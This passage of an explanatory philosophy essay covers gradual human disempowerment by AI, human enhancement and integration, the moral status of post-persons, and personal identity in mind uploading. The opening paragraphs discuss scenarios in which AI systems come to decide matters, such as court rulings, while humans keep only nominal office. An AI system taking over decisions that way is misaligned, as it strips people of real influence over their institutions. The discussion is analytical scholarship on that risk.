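Enhancement could slow this process if it kept human work valuable, but institutions would then depend only on the enhanced people. Even they might keep their jobs but lose their influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects different values from theirs. For example, a judge who accepted nearly every ruling an AI system drafted would still hold office, but the system would decide the cases.

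Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in scenarios like this every feedback loop makes matters worse and no one organises to stop the decline. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do, possibly with serious conflict, before the technology gets that far. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that people may notice the problem and still fail to coordinate, because the companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

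Events in September 2026 gave some support to both sides. Heads of AI companies urged a slowdown, as Jedlička would expect, but President Trump rejected new rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully distinguishes a setback from a catastrophe, in which people must have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

Kulveit and colleagues warn of this future but do not call it inevitable. They recommend measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening human control over institutions, and studying how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

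### Joining as equals

Chalmers's fourth option, integration, would avoid inferiority by making people as capable as the machines, through brain enhancement or through brain emulation followed by enhancement. Because he expects nonbiological systems to outpace brains, he thinks people would probably have to give up their biological core eventually, either by replacing parts of the brain one at a time or by scanning it and running it on a computer. Integration is worth much less to anyone who thinks the same person would not survive the change.

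Integration may also be hard to refuse. According to The New Atlantis's report on a 2009 talk, Chalmers said that once people see others preserved after uploading, and all their friends are doing it, they will have to do it too. An unenhanced person might then choose integration mainly to avoid being left alone.

Kurzweil predicts integration and welcomes it. He keeps the biological brain, but his picture is closer to Chalmers's than it first appears, because the brain would do very little of the thinking. When the artificial part of a mind has a thousand times the capacity of the biological part, the brain supplies about 0.1 percent of the total. After a millionfold expansion, it supplies about 0.0001 percent.

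Kurzweil's view that AI is an extension of people is reasonable for the AI inside a person's own mind, but it does not cover AI systems that nobody has merged with, or rivalry between people who have merged with AI. He also writes that humanity's survival will be in question if people fail to meet the challenges along the way.

Vinge describes integration as the most people could hope for. In his best case, humans become their own successors, and their knowledge of where they came from tempers any injustice. The "stay-behinds", who choose not to change, are treated kindly and may even appear to be "masters of godlike slaves". This appearance would give them no real influence, so they would still be inferiors in Chalmers's sense, and their comfort would depend on how the enhanced people felt about them.

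Vinge did not predict that things would go this well, and he thought some outcomes might be worse than extinction. Just as people use animals, a posthuman society might use minds of human ability as components of larger minds or as controllers inside machines. Some of these minds might be humanlike but so devoted to one task that people today would consider them mentally ill. A society could therefore include minds descended from humans without giving them a life anyone would want.

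Even in the best case, it might be unclear what counts as a member of society if minds could copy and merge parts of themselves, as Vinge expected. He suggested that rules based on the bandwidth of the connection might distinguish oneself from others. Ideas such as one vote per person or a contract between two parties would need rethinking, because they assume separate individuals who stay the same over time.

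In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers what would be left for people to do if everything went well. He imagines a "solved world" in which machines can do every useful task better than people. Jobs would lose their practical point, and so would much else. Nobody would need to study, for instance, if a device could put the knowledge straight into their brain. Bostrom presents this world as a thought experiment, not a prediction, and asks whether life in it could be good. He thinks it could, because people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they value for their own sake. If he is right, Chalmers may exaggerate how much significance people would lose by being inferior. Integration would not fully restore that significance anyway, since even an enhanced person would seldom be needed.

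### Agar's case for staying human

In *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people should not want radical enhancement, meaning enhancement far beyond what is currently possible for humans. He argues against Kurzweil and Bostrom, among others. He does not oppose all enhancement. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) notes that his earlier book defended parents' freedom to choose enhancements for their children.

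Agar mainly argues that some values depend on one's species. Human relationships, art and achievements matter to people as humans, and someone who changed too much might no longer care about them. A posthuman might be very glad to have changed, but that would not make the change a good choice for the human who has to decide. For example, a mother who thought a thousand times faster than her young son would experience his five-second answers as waits of over an hour. She could slow down to talk to him, but she would still live most of her life without him.

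Agar also puts the burden of proof on advocates of radical enhancement. He wants them to show that good outcomes are very probable, not just possible.

Agar's critics reply that being human is not in itself a reason to stay human, and that it is unclear where humanity ends, since a person with many implants could still have entirely human genes. They add that people's present values include some openness to changing those values, as when someone decides to have a child without knowing what kind of parent they will be. These replies weaken the claim that everyone should refuse enhancement, but Agar has still identified a real drawback. The replies also support gradual enhancement better than sudden enhancement, because people could stop if they disliked the changes.

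### Would enhanced people count for more?

People who stayed human might lose relative moral status as well as influence. Moral status is how much a being counts morally in its own right. Most people think a person has higher moral status than a sheep, and some philosophers have asked whether a radically enhanced "post-person" would have higher status than a person.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubted that enhancement would give anyone a higher moral status. On the view he favours, someone is a person because they can reason about what to do and hold others accountable. Everyone who can do this well enough has the same status, even if some do it better than others. A brilliant judge and a person of average intelligence have equal status now, so an enhanced person would be more capable but have the same status as other people.

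Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that there could be another, higher threshold of moral status. He compares moral status to a language school that sorts students into three classes. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability, but a large enough improvement would move one of them to the advanced class. Similarly, differences within the human range might not affect moral status, but a much larger difference might.

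Buchanan answers that nobody can say what the higher threshold would be. Agar expects this, because anyone who fully understood the reasoning that defines a post-person could do it, and would therefore be a post-person. He instead extrapolates from three levels of moral status. Rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. Since practical reasoning has no known upper limit, he thinks there is probably at least one higher level.

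Three levels are not much to extrapolate from, and all three come from human judgements. The step from sheep to persons also involves a new kind of ability, that of being held accountable, while Agar can't name any new ability for the next step. Buchanan's threshold therefore seems the better default, although ruling out post-persons completely would be overconfident.

Agar's account of what would follow is more troubling because he assumes that post-persons would behave morally. Most people accept that it can be right to sacrifice a few people to prevent a disaster, as when power station workers die to stop a reactor from destroying a town, but not to gain a great benefit, such as a medical discovery. They do accept painful experiments on monkeys for that purpose. Agar suggests that people may be protected from such sacrifices only because nobody has higher status than they do. If so, post-persons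 might be justified in experimenting on ordinary people to cure post-persons' diseases. He also thinks that ordinary people would be the last to benefit, as monkeys are today.

This argument depends on the experiments on monkeys being justified. Someone who thinks the experiments are wrong has no reason to accept that similar treatment of humans would be right. The argument also assumes that status protects people only by comparison with others. On Buchanan's view, people are protected by their ability to reason, which they would keep however many post-persons there were.

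Gray (2020) argues in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* that enhancement might lower someone's moral status. On his view, moral status depends partly on vulnerability, and enhanced people would probably be able to control their mental states directly, which would make them less vulnerable. If an enhanced person could switch off pain at will, hurting them would arguably be less serious than hurting someone who could not.

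Equal moral status would not guarantee equal political rights. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* points out that adults exclude children from voting and set up institutions too complicated for them to take part in. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might claim the same right to exclude ordinary people. But children eventually grow up and join. Excluding unenhanced adults would be easier to defend if they could choose enhancement at any time, but then Agar's choice to stay human would mean giving up political rights.

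Agar recommends not creating post-persons, because nobody has a duty to bring them into existence or to meet the needs of beings who never exist. In IEET's *Proteus, meet Leviathan*, the philosopher Russell Blackford recommends a milder policy of not letting the gap in ability between enhanced and unenhanced people grow too large. Both policies need nearly everyone to cooperate, and a gap would open anyway if someone built superintelligent machines. Chalmers and Agar agree that ordinary people could fare badly alongside superior beings. Agar's advice is the better way to avoid this while people can still prevent such beings from existing. If they can't, refusing enhancement would leave them in the position Agar fears.

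## Would a radically enhanced or uploaded person still be the same person?

Integration benefits the people who attempt it only if they survive it. If uploading or radical enhancement ends one person and creates another with the same memories, then the original people have died and their replacements have joined the society of superintelligent minds. Someone might still welcome that, as parents are glad that their children will outlive them. But Chalmers thinks that whether people can play a significant role after a singularity depends on whether human identity can survive enhancement.

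In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) asks two questions. Would an upload be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that upload? If so, would it be the same person as before, or someone new? Answering yes to the first question leaves the second open. An exact twin would also be conscious, but hardly anyone would agree to die because their twin would live on.

### Three ways to upload

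Nobody can yet emulate even a fly convincingly, so all of these methods are speculative:

- **Destructive uploading.** Technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the result into a computer model. Many people expect this to be the first method that works.
- **Gradual uploading.** A tiny robot attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and moves on to the next. This continues until no neurons are left.
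- **Nondestructive uploading.** A scanner records a living brain in enough detail to build the model and leaves the brain unharmed. No existing imaging technology comes close.

Chalmers also considers rebuilding people from records such as brain scans, videos and their writings. He says he writes about uploading in the hope that superintelligent successors will reconstruct him, if only to prove him wrong.

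### Would an upload be conscious?

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect each other, whatever the parts are made of. Biological theorists hold that the material matters. Chalmers is a functionalist, and his main argument imagines gradual uploading:

1. A chip replaces one neuron and responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The person's behaviour doesn't change.
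2. More chips replace more neurons until none remain. Throughout, the person behaves as before and says that they are conscious.
3. If the final system is not conscious, then consciousness either vanished at a single replacement or faded over many.
4. If it vanished suddenly, one neuron, or even one part of a neuron, made the difference between full experience and none. That is very hard to believe.
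5. If it faded, then somewhere along the way there was a person with dim experiences who sincerely described them as vivid.
6. Both options are implausible, so consciousness probably stays throughout.

*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) illustrates the fifth step with Chalmers's example of someone watching a loud basketball game. Halfway through the replacement, the spectator might see pale pink uniforms and hear a distant rumble while reporting bright red and a roaring crowd. Chalmers finds it incredible that a rational person whose brain is working normally could be so wrong. The philosopher Ned Block replies that such a brain is not working normally, because its introspection is failing. Chalmers counts it as normal only because it functions like the original, and they disagree partly about whether that is enough.

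Mogensen offers biological theorists another reply. They could say that consciousness is a kind of brain activity, just as water is a particular chemical rather than any clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace neurons, the overall pattern of activity stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether the object is still a brain. No single replacement would then make consciousness vanish. Halfway through, there might be no fact about whether the spectator is still having the original experience, but they would definitely not be having a dimmer one.

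This requires two controversial assumptions. The first is that consciousness can have borderline cases. The second is that an experience corresponds to a single pattern across much of the brain. If colour depended on one small region, replacing that region first might remove colour and leave sound, and the fading problem would return. The first assumption is harder to accept. A surgeon deciding whether a patient with a half-replaced brain needs an anaesthetic would have to accept that there may be no fact about whether the patient feels pain. Chalmers's argument does not refute biological theories, but it makes them harder to defend.

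### Pigliucci's counter-analysis

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci doubts the argument's assumption that a working replacement for a neuron is possible. According to a critical review from IEET, he gives two main reasons. First, a simulation of a process often lacks what matters about that process. A computer model of rain isn't wet, and a model of photosynthesis doesn't turn sunlight into food. Second, neurons grow, form new connections and respond to chemical signals, and perhaps nothing with a very different chemistry can do all of that.

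Chalmers replies to the first point that wetness depends on the material, but some properties depend only on organisation. A simulated computer, for example, really does compute. He thinks consciousness also depends only on organisation, but his reason is the replacement argument, so this reply cannot persuade anyone who rejects that argument.

Pigliucci's second point is about what engineers will be able to build, and philosophy can't settle it. When the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield raised a similar worry about how neurons adapt, Chalmers replied that a simulation could include the adaptation and its chemistry. He thought this would make the task longer but not impossible, given centuries to work on it.

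Pigliucci denies that processing information is enough by itself to produce consciousness. Blackford and Broderick (2014) note in *Intelligence Unbound*, the collection that contains his chapter, that he does not claim that only living tissue can be conscious. On his view, an artificial neuron with the right physical powers might support consciousness even if a program imitating it did not. This would be a problem for Kurzweil's plan, in which the added neurons are software on remote computers.

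*The Myth of Mind Uploading* (2021) is even more pessimistic. The paper considers it implausible that anyone could build a realistic simulation of a human brain, or that such a simulation would have a mind like the original's. It rejects outright the idea that the original mind would survive.

### The copy and the hundred months

Suppose that uploads are conscious. Chalmers gives one argument that they are not the people they came from, and another that they are.

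For the first, he imagines that a nondestructive scan uploads a man called Dave, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's house and marriage, because BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But destructive uploading creates DigiDave in the same way. If he isn't Dave while the original brain exists, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could make him Dave. Pigliucci uses the same comparison to conclude that destructive uploading is suicide.

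For the second, Chalmers supposes that chips replace 1 percent of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. Replacing 1 percent surely doesn't kill him. If Dave is the same person after each month as he was before it, then he is still the original Dave after 100 months. The body also replaces much of the brain's matter over the years, and few people believe that this slowly kills them. That comparison answers the objection that small steps can add up to a large change, as when a heap of sand loses one grain at a time.

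Chalmers then speeds the process up to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives at every speed, it is unclear why he would die when all the replacements happen at once, as in destructive uploading. The two arguments reach opposite conclusions about the same operation, so at least one must be wrong. Chalmers is fairly confident that people could survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking they would survive destructive uploading too, but he would hesitate to undergo it.

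### What makes someone the same person?

Theories of personal identity disagree about these cases because they require different things for survival:

| Theory | What survival requires | Destructive uploading | Nondestructive uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The same living brain or organism continues | Death | The original survives, and the upload is someone else |
| Psychological | Memories, intentions and other mental states continue, with the right causes | Survival | Both the original and the upload qualify |
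| Closest-continuer | Some later being is the person's most closely related successor | Survival as the upload | Survival as the original |

In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 34 percent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent a biological one. The philosophers were also asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Thirty-eight percent said the person would survive, and 31 percent said the person would die. The 2020 survey included a question directly about uploading, and a little over half of respondents said it would be death.

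Closest-continuer theories avoid the conflict between Chalmers's two arguments, but they make an upload's identity depend on events that make no difference to the upload itself. Suppose a hospital in London scans a patient's brain and starts the upload on a computer in Sydney. On these theories, if the staff then destroy the brain, the upload is the patient. If they leave it intact, the patient is still in London and the upload is someone else.

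### Is slow replacement really different?

Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi doubt that anyone could survive uploading by either method. One of their arguments is that a person who uploaded destructively might be in Australia one moment and the United States the next without passing through the places in between, and objects don't behave like that. Chalmers replies that some do. When Yale University moved to New Haven in the eighteenth century, a decree could have moved it instantly. But a university's location depends partly on what people decide, and persons may be more like trees, which can't be moved by decree.

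Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading has the same problem, because there must be a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the new mind begins. Chalmers replies that they have misunderstood the procedure, because there is a working mind throughout, first 99 percent biological, then 98 percent, and so on. Corabi and Schneider also object that a machine could gradually upload one person to two places. Chalmers answers that both sets of parts form one system while they are connected to the same brain. If they later separate, he says, the case is like splitting a brain in two, which is puzzling with or without computers.

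Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argue that a person who would survive gradual uploading would also survive scanning and copying. Replacing all of a brain's neurons at 1,000 a second would take about 1,000 days. If that is slow enough to survive, they ask at what speed replacement would become fatal, since any exact limit looks arbitrary.

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that the speed of uploading is only a sign of a deeper causal difference. An object that lasts is the main cause of its own later states. In gradual uploading, the old parts are still working while the new ones join them, so Dave's brain helps to produce its own next state. In an instant replacement, nothing of the old brain remains to do this. Similarly, if one of Michelangelo's statues had crumbled to dust, a sculptor who put every grain back in place would have made a replica.

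Weber's explanation gives Chalmers a principled reason to prefer the gradual method, and a patient would be wise to choose a procedure that takes 1,000 days over one that takes an afternoon. The explanation doesn't set an exact limit on how fast the process can go, because the old parts' influence is a matter of degree.

### Does identity matter?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that someone carries on a person's memories and plans, even if that someone is not the same person. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) adapts his argument to uploading. Suppose identity consists of psychological continuity, and a clinic uploads someone to Computer 1. The upload is that person. Now suppose the clinic also starts a second upload on Computer 2. The uploads can't both be the original person, because they are two different people, and neither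 has a better claim than the other. So the original person no longer exists. But if waking up on Computer 1 was as good as ordinary survival, switching on another machine can't have made it as bad as death.

Parfit thought this deserved only modest concern, and less as the connections weaken. Weir turns this into a dilemma for people who want to become posthuman. They usually want to survive the change themselves, which makes sense only if identity is a deep fact, perhaps involving a soul. But they usually believe they can upload because they think a person is just a pattern, and on that view, if Parfit is right, their own survival shouldn't matter much.

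The dilemma is serious for anyone who hopes to escape death by uploading, but it is not an argument for staying biological. If Parfit is right, people also have less reason than they think to care whether they themselves will be alive in their present bodies in ten years.

Chalmers has some sympathy with a more extreme view, on which there are no deep facts about survival and no rational basis for special concern about one's own future. He admits he can't give up this concern himself. He thinks uploading would be as good as ordinary survival if people came to care about their uploaded selves as they now care about their biological future.

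Chalmers believes that the philosopher Jesse Prinz holds a version of the extreme view, but Prinz's commentary, *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2013), is mainly about a different threat. Prinz argues that Chalmers's reasoning proves too much, because it implies that a singularity has already happened. If superintelligent beings are likely, they have probably run many simulated worlds, and humans probably live in one. Prinz adds that the beings running the simulation would destroy humanity before it became a threat to them. Chalmers answers that they would probably leave most simulations unobserved and collect the statistics at the end, so they would have little to fear.

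If people live in a simulation, they are already conscious inside a computer, so consciousness doesn't require being biological in the ordinary sense. But this doesn't help anyone decide whether to upload, because the simulation argument assumes that simulated people can be conscious.

### Agar's wager

Nicholas Agar, who opposes radical enhancement, thinks the uncertainty is itself a reason not to upload. He makes the case in *Humanity's End* and contributed a chapter called "On the Prudential Irrationality of Mind Uploading" to Blackford and Broderick's collection. His argument resembles Pascal's wager about belief in God. If functionalists are right, someone who uploads gets a faster and more capable mind. If John Searle is right that running a program isn't enough for a mind, the same person dies and leaves behind a machine that everyone mistakes for them. By the time uploading is possible,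 medicine will probably offer people who refuse it long and healthy lives, so they would give up comparatively little to avoid the risk of death.

Let *p* be the chance that the person does not survive, *U* the value of life as an upload, and *B* the value of staying biological. Uploading is the better bet only if:

(1 − p) × U > B

If *p* is 10 percent, life as an upload has to be at least 1.11 times as good as staying biological. If *p* is 50 percent, it has to be twice as good, and if *p* is 90 percent, ten times. A small doubt therefore supports Agar's conclusion only if the benefit of uploading is also fairly small. To show that it is, he relies heavily on his view that many human values depend on staying human. Someone who expected the upload's life to be a thousand times better would accept very bad odds.

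The wager also fails for a person who is about to die, because *B* is then close to zero. Chalmers expects a milder version of this problem. He says he would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were an increasingly slow biological life in a society that was leaving him behind.

Watching other people upload would not help much in estimating *p*, because a perfect functional copy would behave normally whether or not it was conscious. Chalmers predicts that people will stop doubting that uploads are conscious once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally. He is probably right about what people will believe, but their friends' behaviour can't show which theory is true.

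### Enhancement without uploading

Someone who never uploads could still change beyond recognition. Vinge thought that immortality makes this unavoidable. He argued that a mind that stayed at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To live indefinitely, it would have to keep growing, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have with its original self once it had become great enough.

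Chalmers thinks a person could survive a complete change of mental architecture if it happened one component at a time and each stage was reasonably continuous with the last. Someone who kept 99 percent of their memories, habits and values each year would meet this condition, but they would have only 37 percent of the originals left after 100 years and about 0.004 percent after 1,000. On Chalmers's view the person would still be alive, though on Parfit's they would have had very little reason at the start to care about the being that existed 1,000 years later.

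Vinge's version is a little different because the later mind keeps everything the original had and adds so much that the original becomes a very small part of the whole. An adult who remembers being six is in a similar position, and most adults still feel some loyalty to the child they were. No one knows whether that loyalty would last through a millionfold expansion.

Fast connections between minds would also blur the line between selves, which Vinge suggested drawing by bandwidth. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain. If each carries 10 bits per second, together they carry about 2 billion, some 50 million times the rate of speech. Surgeons have cut these fibres to treat severe epilepsy, and in some experiments each half then responds to things the other half has not seen. Two people with a link as fast as the one in an intact brain might reasonably wonder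 whether they were still separate people.

Besides having high bandwidth, the link would have to carry signals in both directions and affect what each side remembers, wants and decides. Watching a film doesn't make it part of the viewer, even though the optic nerve carries far more information than speech does. Since these conditions are all matters of degree, a closely linked group might not contain a definite number of people.

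### A mind that is one-thousandth biological

Imagine a woman called Maya who connects her brain to artificial neurons, as Kurzweil predicts people will. At first the artificial part does as much thinking as her brain. If that amount doubles at Kurzweil's rate, the artificial part does a thousand times as much thinking as her brain after about thirteen years, and her brain does about 0.1 percent of the total.

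The artificial part grew gradually, by about 68 percent a year, so roughly 60 percent or more of her capacity at the end of each year had been there at the start. Chalmers would probably say that she survived, as long as the new capacity took up her existing memories and aims. If she had connected the full thousandfold system overnight, 99.9 percent of her mind would have been new, and his condition would be much harder to meet.

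On a biological theory of identity, Maya survived either way because her brain is still alive. She will die when her brain dies, even if 99.9 percent of the thinking continues without a pause.

On a psychological theory, how much of Maya is lost when her brain dies depends on where her memories and desires are. If the artificial part only calculates while the brain supplies the goals, as David Brin imagined, she loses nearly everything that made her Maya, even though the brain provides only 0.1 percent of her capacity. If the artificial part has come to share her memories and desires, she may lose very little.

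The answer also depends on the theory of consciousness. If Searle and Pigliucci are right that running software isn't enough to produce consciousness, the artificial 99.9 percent of Maya's thinking is not conscious. Her experience is then no larger than anyone else's, and the results of the artificial thinking reach her as unexplained hunches. She would have a superhuman assistant, and society would be dealing mostly with the assistant.

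Cutting the connection for a day would help show how the work is divided between Maya's brain and the artificial part. If she could still explain what her projects were for, though not how they worked, her brain would have a real share in running them. If she understood them no better than a stranger would, the artificial part would be running them without her, and she would have taken part in the new society in little more than name.
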